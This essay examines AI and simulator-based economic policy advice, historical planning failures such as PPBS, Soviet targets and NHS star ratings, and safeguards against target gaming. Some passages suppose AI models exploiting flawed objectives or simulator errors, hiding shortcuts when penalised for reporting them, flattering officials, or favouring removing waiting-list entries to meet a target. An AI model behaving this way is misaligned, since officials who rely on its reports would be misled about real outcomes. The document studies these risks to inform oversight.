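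The planner's objective was the sum of each worker's utility, or satisfaction, divided by the worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives more weight to the poor, but it can also raise the planner's score when a worker becomes worse off. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and has a utility of 40,000, which adds 0.8 to the score. If a new tax leads the worker to earn only $25,000 and utility drops to 30,000, the worker adds 1.2. The distribution of incomes before tax stayed stable in the experiment, so the planner does not seem to have exploited this flaw, though a stronger optimizer might.

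In the main test, the planner raised the score 93 percent above its level under current US federal tax rates. The size of this gain depends on an unusual assumption about how much workers care about fair taxation. Each worker had a view of what was fair, and a language model judged whether the tax schedule satisfied it. One entrepreneur, for example, wanted to keep at least 65 cents of each additional dollar. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that being one tax bracket away from a worker's ideal would halve the worker's utility. A planner could therefore double a worker's utility by changing the verdict from dissatisfied to satisfied, even if the worker's income hardly changed.

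A Saez schedule scored higher than the planner in both of the main comparisons and beat the US rates by 114 percent in the test with biographies, although the abstract says the planner improved on Saez solutions. The comparison somewhat favored the Saez schedules, because the researchers found them by adjusting the language model's own solution. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner achieved a better social outcome than the Saez schedule in a different simulation. The two results don't settle which planner is better, because each research team built its own simulated economy.

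The planner's success also depended on its instructions. It reached 84.9 percent of the best possible score when prompts told it both to explore and to settle on the best schedule found so far, but only 63 percent without the instruction to settle. In another comparison, replacing Llama with GPT-4o raised the result from 90 to 98.2 percent. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, which would probably get closer to the maximum of whatever objective the researchers wrote.

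Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other and set taxes that favored themselves, though nobody had programmed them to form an alliance. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. In a separate run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose sharply under some winners and declined under others. A run with three simulated workers is weak evidence about elections, but it is a clear example of a majority using a fair procedure to exploit a minority.

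### Planning for GDP, welfare or a pension fund

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) tied their simulated people more closely to data. They trained a program on US household surveys from 2014 to 2018 to predict how much households would spend and work. They then connected the simulated households to a standard model of firms, banks and government, and adjusted it to match the American economy from 2015 to 2019.

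In these experiments, a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chose tax or pension policy year by year. In one condition it chose unaided. In the other, it proposed several policies, tried each in the simulator and picked the one with the best result. The table shows how much the second method changed outcomes by the final year, compared with unaided choice. The epidemic is a simulated shock that reduces working hours and productivity in 2020.

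| Goal | Policy | Change in the goal | Change in hours worked | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Taxes | +8.9% | +13.3% | +8.9% |
| GDP, with an epidemic | Taxes | +10.3% | +15.3% | +10.3% |
| GDP | Pensions | +2.1% | +3.1% | +2.1% |
| GDP, with an epidemic | Pensions | +2.7% | +4.1% | +2.7% |
| Social welfare | Taxes | +34.4% | −12.4% | −11.1% |
| Size of the pension fund | Pensions | +87.1% | −3.4% | −2.5% |

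When the goal was GDP, the model generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes. After-tax income began to rise in 2015, hours worked in 2016, and consumption in 2017. People produced more mainly because they worked more. Hours rose by 13.3 percent, which would take a 40-hour week to about 45 hours, and GDP does not count the free time they lost. Because hours rose faster than GDP, output per hour fell by about 4 percent. When it chose pension policy, the model raised GDP by making people retire later, and their consumption rose only modestly.

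When the goal was social welfare, which counts work as a negative, the same language model using the same simulator raised taxes and made them more progressive. Hours worked and GDP fell. When the goal was to build up the pension fund, it raised the average contribution rate from 9.4 to 17.5 percent, whereas it had generally lowered the rate when the gowas to increase GDP. A minister who asked only for the "best" tax policy could receive different recommendations depending on which measure someone had entered.

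The size of the GDP gain is less certain than its direction. Mi and colleagues scored both methods in the simulator that the aided model had already used to compare its options, which gave that model an advantage. Its policies do well in the simulated economy, but only a test outside that simulator could show whether they would do well in the United States.

Changes in working hours drive the gain, but they are among the hardest things for the simulator to predict. Its error was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is the error from assuming that everybody's hours change by the average amount. It also predicted that only about 7 percent of people would have no working hours, compared with 24.1 percent in the survey data. The simulation may therefore overstate how much a cut in taxes on earnings would raise work, and so GDP.

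### Plausible advice with bad scores

Economic advice from a language model can sound sensible whether or not it would work. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) proposes testing such advice in six established types of economic model. Each quarter, the language model would choose an action, such as changing interest rates, and a simulator would calculate the effect. The score adds up the squared distances from targets for measures such as inflation and output, so missing a target by 4 points counts four times as much as missing it by 2.

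Their October 2026 paper leaves the results for language models blank, so it does not yet show whether the models give good advice. It reports a trial in which the researchers picked the actions by hand. Lower scores are better.

| Situation | Interest rate change | Score without action | Score with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Cut of 0.05 | 216 | 219 |
| Recession | Cut of 0.50 | 216 | 248 |
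| High inflation and weak output, with extra weight on inflation | Rise of 0.05 | 334 | 333 |
| High inflation and weak output, with standard weights | Rise of 0.50 | 369 | 378 |
| Rising business costs | Rise of 0.25 | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Cutting interest rates in a recession, the textbook advice, made the score worse here, and a bigger cut made it worse still. The only action that helped was a very small rate rise, judged with extra weight on inflation. It differed from the larger rise in both size and weighting, so the table cannot show which of the two mattered.

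Dubey and colleagues suspect that the scoring period was too short. Lower interest rates can take several quarters to help, while some drawbacks appear immediately. Their reward also subtracts a penalty for large actions, so a model trained on it might learn that doing nothing is safest. They plan to try longer periods, which is reasonable. But if researchers keep lengthening the period until the textbook remedy comes out ahead, they are no longer testing it. The Army had similar freedom when it chose whether to assume its flood-control works in North Dakota would last 50 years or 100.

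### What a simulator can test

The builders of a simulator choose both the model of the economy and the reward, so a high score shows only that a policy does well under those choices. Health planners had the same problem in 1966 when they ranked a seat belt campaign first. They had guessed how many drivers would respond, and only a trial with real drivers could test that guess. If a planner's figures are wrong, the plan that scores best may not be best for the real country, and a faster search won't correct the error.

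Simulators are still useful for working out what follows from an assumption, even if the percentages they produce are inaccurate. A finance ministry could learn from the AI Economist that a tax schedule with high rates in the middle gives people a reason to bunch their income, and then check whether its own taxpayers can do so. It could also learn from the Economic World Model that raising GDP and raising welfare may require opposite policies.

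A good forecasting record is less reassuring than it seems. Using data updated each year, Mi and colleagues forecast American output in 2024 to within 0.8 percent. But output usually changes by only a few percent a year, so forecasting its level one year ahead is much easier than predicting how people would respond to a tax they have never faced. In a longer forecast starting from 2014, the simulator predicted the level of output better than a life-cycle model from 1999 did, but predicted its annual growth slightly worse. Neither predicted the fall in output in 2020.

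The two models also predicted different effects from the same policy. Mi and colleagues simulated a government that borrows heavily in the early years. Output rose by 0.1 percent in their simulator but fell by 0.5 percent in the older model, where the borrowing also reduced the stock of productive capital. A ministry that consulted only one model would not know that the other gave the opposite result. The researchers could not tell which model was right, because no country can be observed both with and without the borrowing.

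The strongest evidence comes from experiments that tested the learned policy on people. With human players, the AI Economist lost most of its advantage on its main objective, and people rejected the redistribution rule trained on self-interested players. Even these tests were short games for small sums. The redistribution game lasted less than half an hour and paid at most £8, so it provides little evidence about whether people would move abroad, retire early or vote out a government because of a tax.

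Besides deceiving themselves, people could use such a system to deceive others. "The AI Economist" warned in 2021 that someone could manipulate a future version of the system to increase inequality and hide that choice behind its results. This would be easier than falsifying a forecast, because a small change to the weights in the objective can change the recommendation while every calculation remains correct.

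### When the model reports on its own work

An official who asks a model to test 50 tax plans will usually read its summary instead of repeating the tests, so the reliability of the advice depends on the summary's accuracy.

Dubey and colleagues designed their test so that persuasive writing cannot help the model. The model may give a short reason for each action, but the simulator uses only the chosen instrument and the size of the change. The researchers also plan to run the same economy without any action for comparison, and to report how far the economy missed its targets alongside the model's reward.

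A ministry would need similar checks. An analyst can rerun a simulation to check whether a model's pension plan raises simulated GDP by the reported 3 percent, but the ministry has to keep someone on staff who knows how.

Punishing a model for admitting a shortcut could make its reports less reliable. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of 100 tests and mentions all of them. If its developers penalize every mention, the model might learn to mention only 10 while still taking 30. An official who counts the mentions would think shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds. Soviet managers similarly hid spare capacity because reporting it honestly brought a higher target.

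A model could also get a high score by exploiting an error in the simulated economy, such as households that keep working when taxes leave them almost no pay. Simulated GDP would be high, and a summary that left out the households' pay would make the plan look like a success.

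## What the record predicts for AI advice and which safeguards have been tried

The history of the four programs supports five testable predictions about AI advice to governments, though the programs differed too much from today's AI for that history to be conclusive.

### Five predictions

The record suggests a prediction that aims with numbers attached will crowd out aims without them, as the body count crowded out the stability of South Vietnam. A ministry could test this by giving a model the same decision twice, once with patients' dignity expressed as a score and once with it described in a sentence. If the model gives dignity about the same weight both times, the prediction is wrong for that model. It may well be wrong, because a language model, unlike linear programming, can take account of an aim stated in words.

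People will adapt to whatever criterion the AI applies, as steel mills did when they rolled thicker sheets to meet targets set in tons. Suppose a model scores charities' grant applications. By the third year, applicants will have learned what scores well. If high scores still identify good projects as reliably as they did in the first year, the prediction is wrong. The best reason to doubt the prediction is that a model can use hundreds of features of an application, so applicants have no single figure to aim at.

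Reports will become less accurate as more depends on them, as they did when Soviet managers had bonuses at stake. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing schools' own reports with an independent survey, before and after an AI starts using the reports to recommend budgets. If the gap does not widen, the prediction fails. The main difference from the Soviet case is that software can cross-check every report instead of a few. That could expose a factory whose electricity bill was too small for its claimed output, but not the Ukrainian potato fraud, in which both sets of accounts matched.

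Whoever writes the objective and the categories will gain power, as officials did under PPBS when they chose whether a school lunch counted as nutrition or agriculture. To test how much this matters, two ministries could each write criteria for the same 50 spending bids and have one model rank the bids under each set. If the rankings largely agree, it matters little who writes the criteria. A ministry that dislikes another's criteria can also rerun the analysis with its own in minutes if it has the data, whereas in 1966 it would have needed a staff of analysts.

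Offices will produce the AI paperwork and decide as before, as most agencies did with PPBS. To test this prediction, officials could write down a provisional decision before they see the advice. The prediction fails if their final decisions often move toward the advice. It is probably the weakest of the five predictions, because a PPBS memorandum added to an official's normal work, whereas an AI draft replaces some of it. Officials may even rely on AI too readily. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, among the risks of using AI to evaluate policies.

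The predictions about power and paperwork conflict, since writing the criteria brings no power if everyone ignores the result. Both could still hold in different places, because an office will fight over the criteria if its budget depends on the ranking and file the ranking away otherwise.

### How AI differs from the old programs

Analysts in the 1960s had time to try only a few criteria, but a model can try hundreds. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) compared 13 ways of using software to apply an organization's rules to 600 test cases, then ranked them on several kinds of score, combined using 286 different sets of weights. The paper's full system came first under 35.1 percent of the weightings and a simple keyword search under 33.9 percent, even though the keyword search made the right decision in only 28.5 percent of cases, the lowest share of the 13. Someone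 who saw only one ranking could easily have picked the keyword search. Trying many weights exposes this problem, but an official still has to choose which weights to use.

A model can also look for evidence against a plan, as Enthoven's office once did with combat records from Vietnam. It could do so before every major decision, and a minister could insist that the strongest contrary evidence appear on the first page.

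Relying on AI can also make reviews less independent. If two reviewers work independently and each misses one error in ten, both will miss the same error only one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same model, they may miss the same errors, and the second review then adds almost nothing. Medaglia warns that governments may come to depend on a few dominant vendors, which would make shared errors more likely. The American armed services' separate plans before 1961 were wasteful, but they did not all contain the same errors.

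A model that has learned to please users may also search less thoroughly for contrary evidence when an official makes a preference obvious. The chatbot that gave opposite verdicts to two German politicians' offices points to this risk, though it had more information than the politicians' party labels.

People subject to a rule can now use AI too. A Soviet manager who falsified a plan often needed accomplices who would tell the same story. Harrison notes that courts tried many frauds with one or two defendants but few with three to five, and infers that rings of three to five were best at avoiding detection. A firm can now ask a model to read a published rule, find the cheapest way to satisfy it and write the supporting documents. The firm would still need a customer who never received the goods to keep quiet, but it needs no accomplice to word an application so that it scores well.

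### Whether explicit objectives were to blame

The old programs had poor data and too few analysts, and some served leaders whom nobody could overrule. If those were the causes of failure, a democracy with good AI could state its objectives and pursue them safely. England's health service is a useful test of this because it operated under an elected government, with professional auditors and a free press.

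From 2001 the government rated each part of the National Health Service (NHS) in England from zero to three stars, using a few key targets and a longer list of indicators, about 50 in all. Managers of poorly rated hospitals faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) treated the difference as a natural experiment.

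Reported waits in England fell sharply. By March 2003 hardly any English patients had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked.

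Patients confirmed only part of the improvement. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 percent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had been. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so some of the gain was probably real.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, with a suspicious number of calls recorded at just under the 8-minute limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not count. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

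The damage in England, as in the Soviet Union, came from strongly rewarding people for figures they supplied themselves. Gaming therefore doesn't require a dictatorship or primitive records. But an explicit objective alone was not enough to cause it. The health planners of 1966 ranked cancer programs by cost per death averted, and nobody falsified a screening to improve the ranking, because no clinic's income depended on it.

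Poor data and a shortage of analysts explain more of what went wrong with PPBS, and AI can partly relieve both. But it does not remove a hospital manager's reason to misreport, so the predictions most likely to hold for AI are that people will adapt to the criterion and that reports will get worse.

### Safeguards that governments have tried

McNamara's analysts circulated draft memoranda to the military services for rebuttal before the secretary made his recommendations to the president. The drafts gave opponents explicit figures to attack, and the services hired their own analysts to do it. This required a second set of staff and a good deal of argument. Rebuttal fails when the critics benefit from the same mistake, as the Army and the Air Force both did from the inflated count of Soviet divisions. AI greatly reduces the work of rebuttal, since any department can ask a model to attack another's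 draft, but if the same model wrote the draft, it may overlook the same mistakes.

The Soviet Communist Party's control commission did not answer to the ministries it investigated, and it was quite good at establishing facts once it opened a case. But its files contain fewer than five substantiated plan frauds a year, and more than half came from the fifth of the population living closest to Moscow. Harrison reports that the commission discounted evidence against politically valuable officials. A Soviet statistician said in 1989 that the fire directed at false reporting "weakens when the target becomes more significant". Superiors sometimes held on to evidence of wrongdoing without acting on it, because a compromised subordinate was easier to control.

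The insiders who reported fraud suffered most under this system. Many complained about their own bosses, the party did little to protect them, and retaliation was normal. An inspector of government AI would face a similar difficulty if the prime minister's office had chosen the AI, and would depend just as heavily on staff willing to say that its advice was wrong.

Unannounced or random checks have a better record, although England used them too rarely. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending, made spot checks on waiting lists at 41 trusts, the organizations that run English hospitals. It found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The previous year, national auditors had identified nine trusts that had altered their lists improperly, three of them for about three years or more. Five of the nine cases were discovered only after pressure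 from outsiders. Bevan and Hood point out that the lack of systematic auditing suited a government that wanted good news.

A check also deters people only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false report is worth £100,000 to a hospital and inspectors visit one hospital in ten each year. Even if every visit exposes the lie, the hospital gains on average from lying unless the penalty exceeds £1 million. Doubling the number of visits would halve the penalty required but double the cost of inspection.

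Bevan and Hood proposed keeping some details of the checks secret until the year is over. A government could publish in advance how it will choose which hospitals and measures to check, but not what it chose. Their evidence does not show how well this would work. It is also less fair, because a manager could lose a job over an unannounced measure.

Several measures with weak rewards should distort effort less than one measure with a strong reward. Scotland and Wales assessed their hospitals without concentrating on a few key targets or tying the results to direct penalties, and their long waits generally did not improve. Slower progress is thus a drawback of weak rewards, though the countries may have differed in other ways. Adding measures while keeping strong rewards is not a good substitute for weakening the rewards. England's star ratings used about 50 measures, yet one study found no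 relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

When a target has an expiry date, the government has to decide whether it is still worth having. The closest recent English example is an interim goal for 65 percent of patients to be within the 18-week limit for planned treatment by March 2026. Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026) records the minister Karin Smyth telling Parliament that the NHS had met it. Shortly before the deadline, Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* (2026) had described a "last minute scramble" and warned that such progress was hard to sustain. The scramble resembles the end-of-month rush in Soviet factories.

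A deadline for meeting a target encourages hospitals to rush, but a date on which the target lapses does not. If officials renew a lapsed target at the level hospitals have just reached, though, the ratchet effect returns. Ending a target can also weaken the checks that came with it. When England prepared to abolish the star ratings, the new system relied more on self-assessment and less on visits, so Bevan and Hood expected it to uncover less gaming.

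Public records of how officials use algorithms help outsiders challenge that use. Medaglia recounts that civil society groups in France objected to the family benefits agency's system for detecting fraud and overpayment, arguing that its criteria assigned higher risk to disabled people and single mothers. The groups had to know something about the criteria to make that argument. But people can also use such information to lower their scores.

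For language models, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, recommend naming a person who answers for each decision the model contributes to and requiring fuller disclosure when it contributes to a policy's substance than when it corrects the grammar. This guidance is sensible, but they did not test it. A complete record also does not prove that a decision was right. One version of the system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested recorded everything an auditor would need in every case, yet its decision matched the expected one in only 53.8 percent of cases. They used a small model and invented policies, so a leading model would probably score higher.

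### An AI asked to cut hospital waiting times

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on its waiting list, of whom 600 have waited less than 18 weeks and 400 have waited longer. The ministry wants the share under 18 weeks to reach 65 percent. The manager asks an AI for the quickest way to meet that target.

The hospital could pay for extra sessions and treat 77 of the patients who have waited longest. That would leave 600 of the remaining 923, or 65 percent, under the limit. It could instead remove 77 long-waiting entries that do not seem to belong on the list, or cancel follow-up appointments so that its doctors can treat 77 new patients. All three options produce the same figure. As in the earlier example of the health ministry's telephone calls, a request that mentions only speed and the target favors removing entries.

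The English NHS has paid hospitals to remove entries from their waiting lists. Officials call this validation, and it is often justified, since some people on the list have died, had treatment elsewhere or appear twice. *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), compiled by the opposition's health spokesman, sets out ministers' answers. Hospitals received £33 for each entry they closed above an agreed baseline. The payments came to £32.5 million in 2025–26, enough for nearly a million closures at that rate. The health department said it had not estimated the return on this spending during the first drive, from April to June 2025, and did not hold the number of entries that validation had removed.

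It is hard to tell how much of the recent fall in the list came from treatment. BBC's *Hospital treatments failing to meet demand, say experts* cites internal documents showing that validation took 100,000 off the list in April and May 2025, and that the list would otherwise have grown. Since then, the dispute has centered on "unreported removals", entries that disappear without a matching report. If a list starts the month with 1,000 patients, 200 join, 180 are reported as completed cases and 990 remain at the end, there were 30 unreported removals.

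The trade journal HSJ reports research by two health charities which concluded that most of the reduction in the hospital waiting list did not come from increased clinical activity. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* attributed only about 17 percent of the improvement to extra unreported removals and 83 percent to clinical activity. These findings can both be right because Sky's 17 percent is a share of the whole turnaround, from a list that had been growing to one that was shrinking. By Sky's figures, the list fell by 330,000 and would have fallen by only 110,000 without the extra removals, so they account for two-thirds of the fall. An AI asked how much of the improvement came from treating patients could therefore give a correct answer that supports either the minister or the opposition.

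Unreported removals include many patients whom hospitals had not abandoned. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) found that at least 73 percent of unreported removals in 2025 involved some hospital care, compared with at least 87 percent of reported completions. Many are cases that a hospital closed too late for the monthly count. A small minority of the records included a reason, and in 49 percent of these the patient had started treatment. NHS England was examining its own figures, but it published its method and explained why 73 percent is a minimum.

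The table applies each safeguard to the AI's advice.

| Safeguard | What it would probably catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal by doctors and patient groups | Harm from canceled follow-ups | Removals that suit both hospital and ministry, if no patient knows of them |
| Independent inspector | Figures that mix treatment with removals | Reasons that hospitals never recorded |
| Random checks of records | Altered dates and wrongly closed entries | Neglected follow-ups, if the checks cover only the waiting list |
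| Several measures, weak rewards | Longer follow-up waits, if they are on the list of measures | Harm outside the listed measures |
| Expiry date | A target that has stopped being useful | Gaming before the date arrives |
| Public record of AI use | A request that mentioned only the target | What happened to the patients |

England has already tried having an inspector check official figures. In March 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation judged in *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026) that the waiting figures still met its code of practice, but asked for more information by April on unreported removals. NHS England published its explanation that month. In July, the regulator wrote that the statistics still did not fully show what was driving changes in the list. It had obtained a better explanation of the total, but could not supply the missing reasons because nobody had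 collected them.

Members of Parliament had no more success. The opposition counted 26 attempts to learn about removals between September 2025 and June 2026, and only four got an answer to the specific question. The count is partisan, but no one disputes that the department admitted it did not hold the central figure. Publishing the hospital's request to the AI would not have supplied that figure either.

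A better-worded request would help with the follow-ups. If the manager adds that no patient should lose their sight because of a delayed appointment, a capable model will probably reject that option, as long as it has access to the follow-up list. But a closed entry doesn't show whether the patient still needs an operation.

The cheapest way to find out is to ask the patients. If an independent office telephoned the patients behind 200 randomly chosen removals and found that 10 still needed treatment, the estimated error rate would be 5 percent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 9 percent. The department estimated that the drive of April to June 2025 produced about 250,000 more removals than the same period a year earlier. If the sample came from those additional removals, roughly 7,000 to 22,000 of them would have been wrong. The estimate would be too low if the patients who still needed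 care were the hardest to reach, so the office would have to keep trying those who did not answer.
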